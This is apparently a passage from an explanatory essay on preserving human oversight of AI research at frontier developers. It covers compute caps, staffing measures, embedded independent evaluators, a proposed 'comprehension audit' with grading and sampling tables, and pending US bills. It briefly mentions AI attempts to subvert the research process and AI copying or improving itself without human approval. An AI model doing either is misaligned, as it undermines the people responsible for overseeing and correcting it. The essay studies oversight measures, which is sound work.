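Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of computing power that companies use for research that makes models more capable. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% for this research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving itself, by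 about a year. A cap on all such research would prevent the kind of substitution OpenAI recorded, but companies could try to describe the research as something else.

### Counting people and admitting outsiders

To find out how much of the research people still see, Chan and colleagues propose that companies track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, and how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions. These are three of the paper's 14 measures. Companies could also list what AI systems have permission to do and count AI's attempts to subvert the research process.

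Each measure has weaknesses, so Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. For instance, they would worry if AI's role in high-stakes decisions grew while people were finding more defects in AI-made work. Because some of the figures are commercially sensitive, companies could report them to governments in confidence, and governments could publish industry-wide totals. Outsiders could estimate headcounts from public sources.

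Bodkin and colleagues object that such figures tend to reveal a problem after it has happened, and that nobody has said what value should make a company stop. The figures also measure the conditions for oversight more than oversight itself. A company could report that 2,000 researchers spend half their time on review, even if most of them approve work they don't understand.

Outside assessors can inspect a company's work directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research,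 Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These assessors have some advantages over an engineer who happens to notice a problem, since reporting problems is their job and they can compare what a company promised with what it does. But six people can look at only a small part of a company's work, and they have to know where to look. Redactions also limit what everyone else learns from them. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. Amodei describes the assessors' role as verifying safety practices, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment, which doesn't include stopping a project.

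The assessors are also there because the companies invited them. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier developer to admit such evaluators, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already proposed requiring developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors and government agencies. Until such a law exists, an assessor who criticises a company too sharply may worry about losing access.

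### Testing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit", in which outside auditors test whether people at a company understand their own work, and the work stops if they don't. It resembles the oral examination for a doctorate, except that a whole team can answer the questions.

The auditors first learn how the company works. They then follow its projects and choose a "contribution" to examine, such as a finished experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains its models. They choose some contributions at random and others because something suggests that people paid them too little attention. A contribution may be the work of hundreds of agents, but the people who directed it and accepted the results remain responsible for all of it.

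The auditors study the code, results and records before notifying the team, which then has only a short time to prepare. The team chooses who will attend, but the auditors check the names against the records and can call others who played a real part. The meeting lasts perhaps 90 minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

The questions cover five areas. The team must deeply understand the design, how the software behaves, and the process that led to the result. It must also know the main findings and their analysis well. It doesn't have to explain the internal causes of the model's behavior beyond what the field generally knows. At least one person must be able to answer questions on each important point. The auditors try to establish what people understood when they approved the work, not what they have learned since.

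| Grade | What the auditors found | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Adequate understanding in every area examined | Work continues, perhaps with optional advice |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical area, or one left by a departing colleague | A manager must fix the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | A serious gap, or a pattern of weak understanding, in something important | The team stops developing the contribution, and the company pauses any release that depends on it, including internal use, until the team fixes the problem |

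After repeated failures, a whole unit can lose its permission to release anything, and the company may have to withdraw earlier releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions normally stay in place during the appeal. If an expert leaves, the people who extend that expert's work have a limited time to understand it themselves. Bodkin and colleagues suggest two months for important systems.

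The formula for the chance of at least one objector also works for random audits. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, 22 random audits have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9^22) of finding at least one failure.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Chance that 22 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 230 |
| 5% | 68% | 45 |
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
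| 25% | 99.8% | 9 |

Random audits can serve their main purpose, which is to reveal when people have generally stopped understanding their work, but they are much less likely to catch any particular failure. If 100 of a company's 1,000 contributions would fail an audit, 22 random audits would find about two of them on average. Auditors can improve those odds by choosing suspicious cases, if the signs they look for reliably predict failure.

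The audit checks whether people can see what they are doing, and leaves it to them to raise any objection. A pass doesn't mean the work is safe or wise. Errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures. In one of the paper's fictional examples, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it understands the part it put off. A team that fully understood a dangerous project could also pass.

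Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues admit that their grading rules need testing, and propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits in which the company would not have to stop anything. Two auditors would grade each team separately, and the grading rules would pass if the two agreed at least 90% of the time. If the auditors found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work or the audits were too easy.

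The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or around 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the initial training and access. That is a small expense for a frontier developer. Finding the auditors may be harder, because they need expert technical knowledge and the companies are competing to hire the few people who have it.

Teams might rehearse for an audit. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice leaves little time for it, and that auditors can ask unexpected follow-up questions and treat rehearsed answers as no evidence of understanding. They also want companies to promise not to punish individuals for a failed audit, which would give people less reason to cheat. But a team whose release depends on the result would still have a strong reason to. Some rehearsal might help, since a team that studies its own code before every release will understand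 it better.

The most serious objection is that a company could refuse the audits, or weaken them when a competitor got ahead. Bodkin and colleagues agree that a legal requirement would be the best protection, but they are somewhat encouraged that Anthropic and OpenAI have already admitted outside assessors. Neither company has agreed to let assessors test what its staff understand, though, and admitting assessors is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop when they find a problem.

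### Who can say no

An engineer's refusal mattered because few others could do the work. A law can make a refusal matter in the same way by requiring a particular person's approval. In 2024, a group of scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Under that rule, someone would have to take part in the work as well as approve it.

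Approval fatigue could make approval alone a formality. Bodkin and colleagues consider approval meaningless without understanding, so they want to test the approvers' understanding. They point out that other industries already certify the knowledge of people in positions of responsibility, such as nuclear reactor operators. But engineers understand how a reactor works much better than how a large AI model works.

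Amodei proposes giving governments the power to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports the power but expects arguments over how to use it, because the science of judging these risks is too immature to settle them. A government agency would at least be publicly accountable for its refusals, unlike OpenAI's employees. But it would also be a single point of failure, whereas any one of many engineers could object.

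*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None had become law by then. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

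Approval before release would come too late for some of these dangers, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Evaluators inside the company could see that work. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintentional harm their models cause to others, which would give managers a financial reason to listen to an engineer's warning. Amodei wants liability to remain in force alongside new rules, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it is vital but can't ensure safety by itself. A company may not be able to pay for a large enough disaster, and compensation comes only after the harm.

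Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it at the beginning of January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
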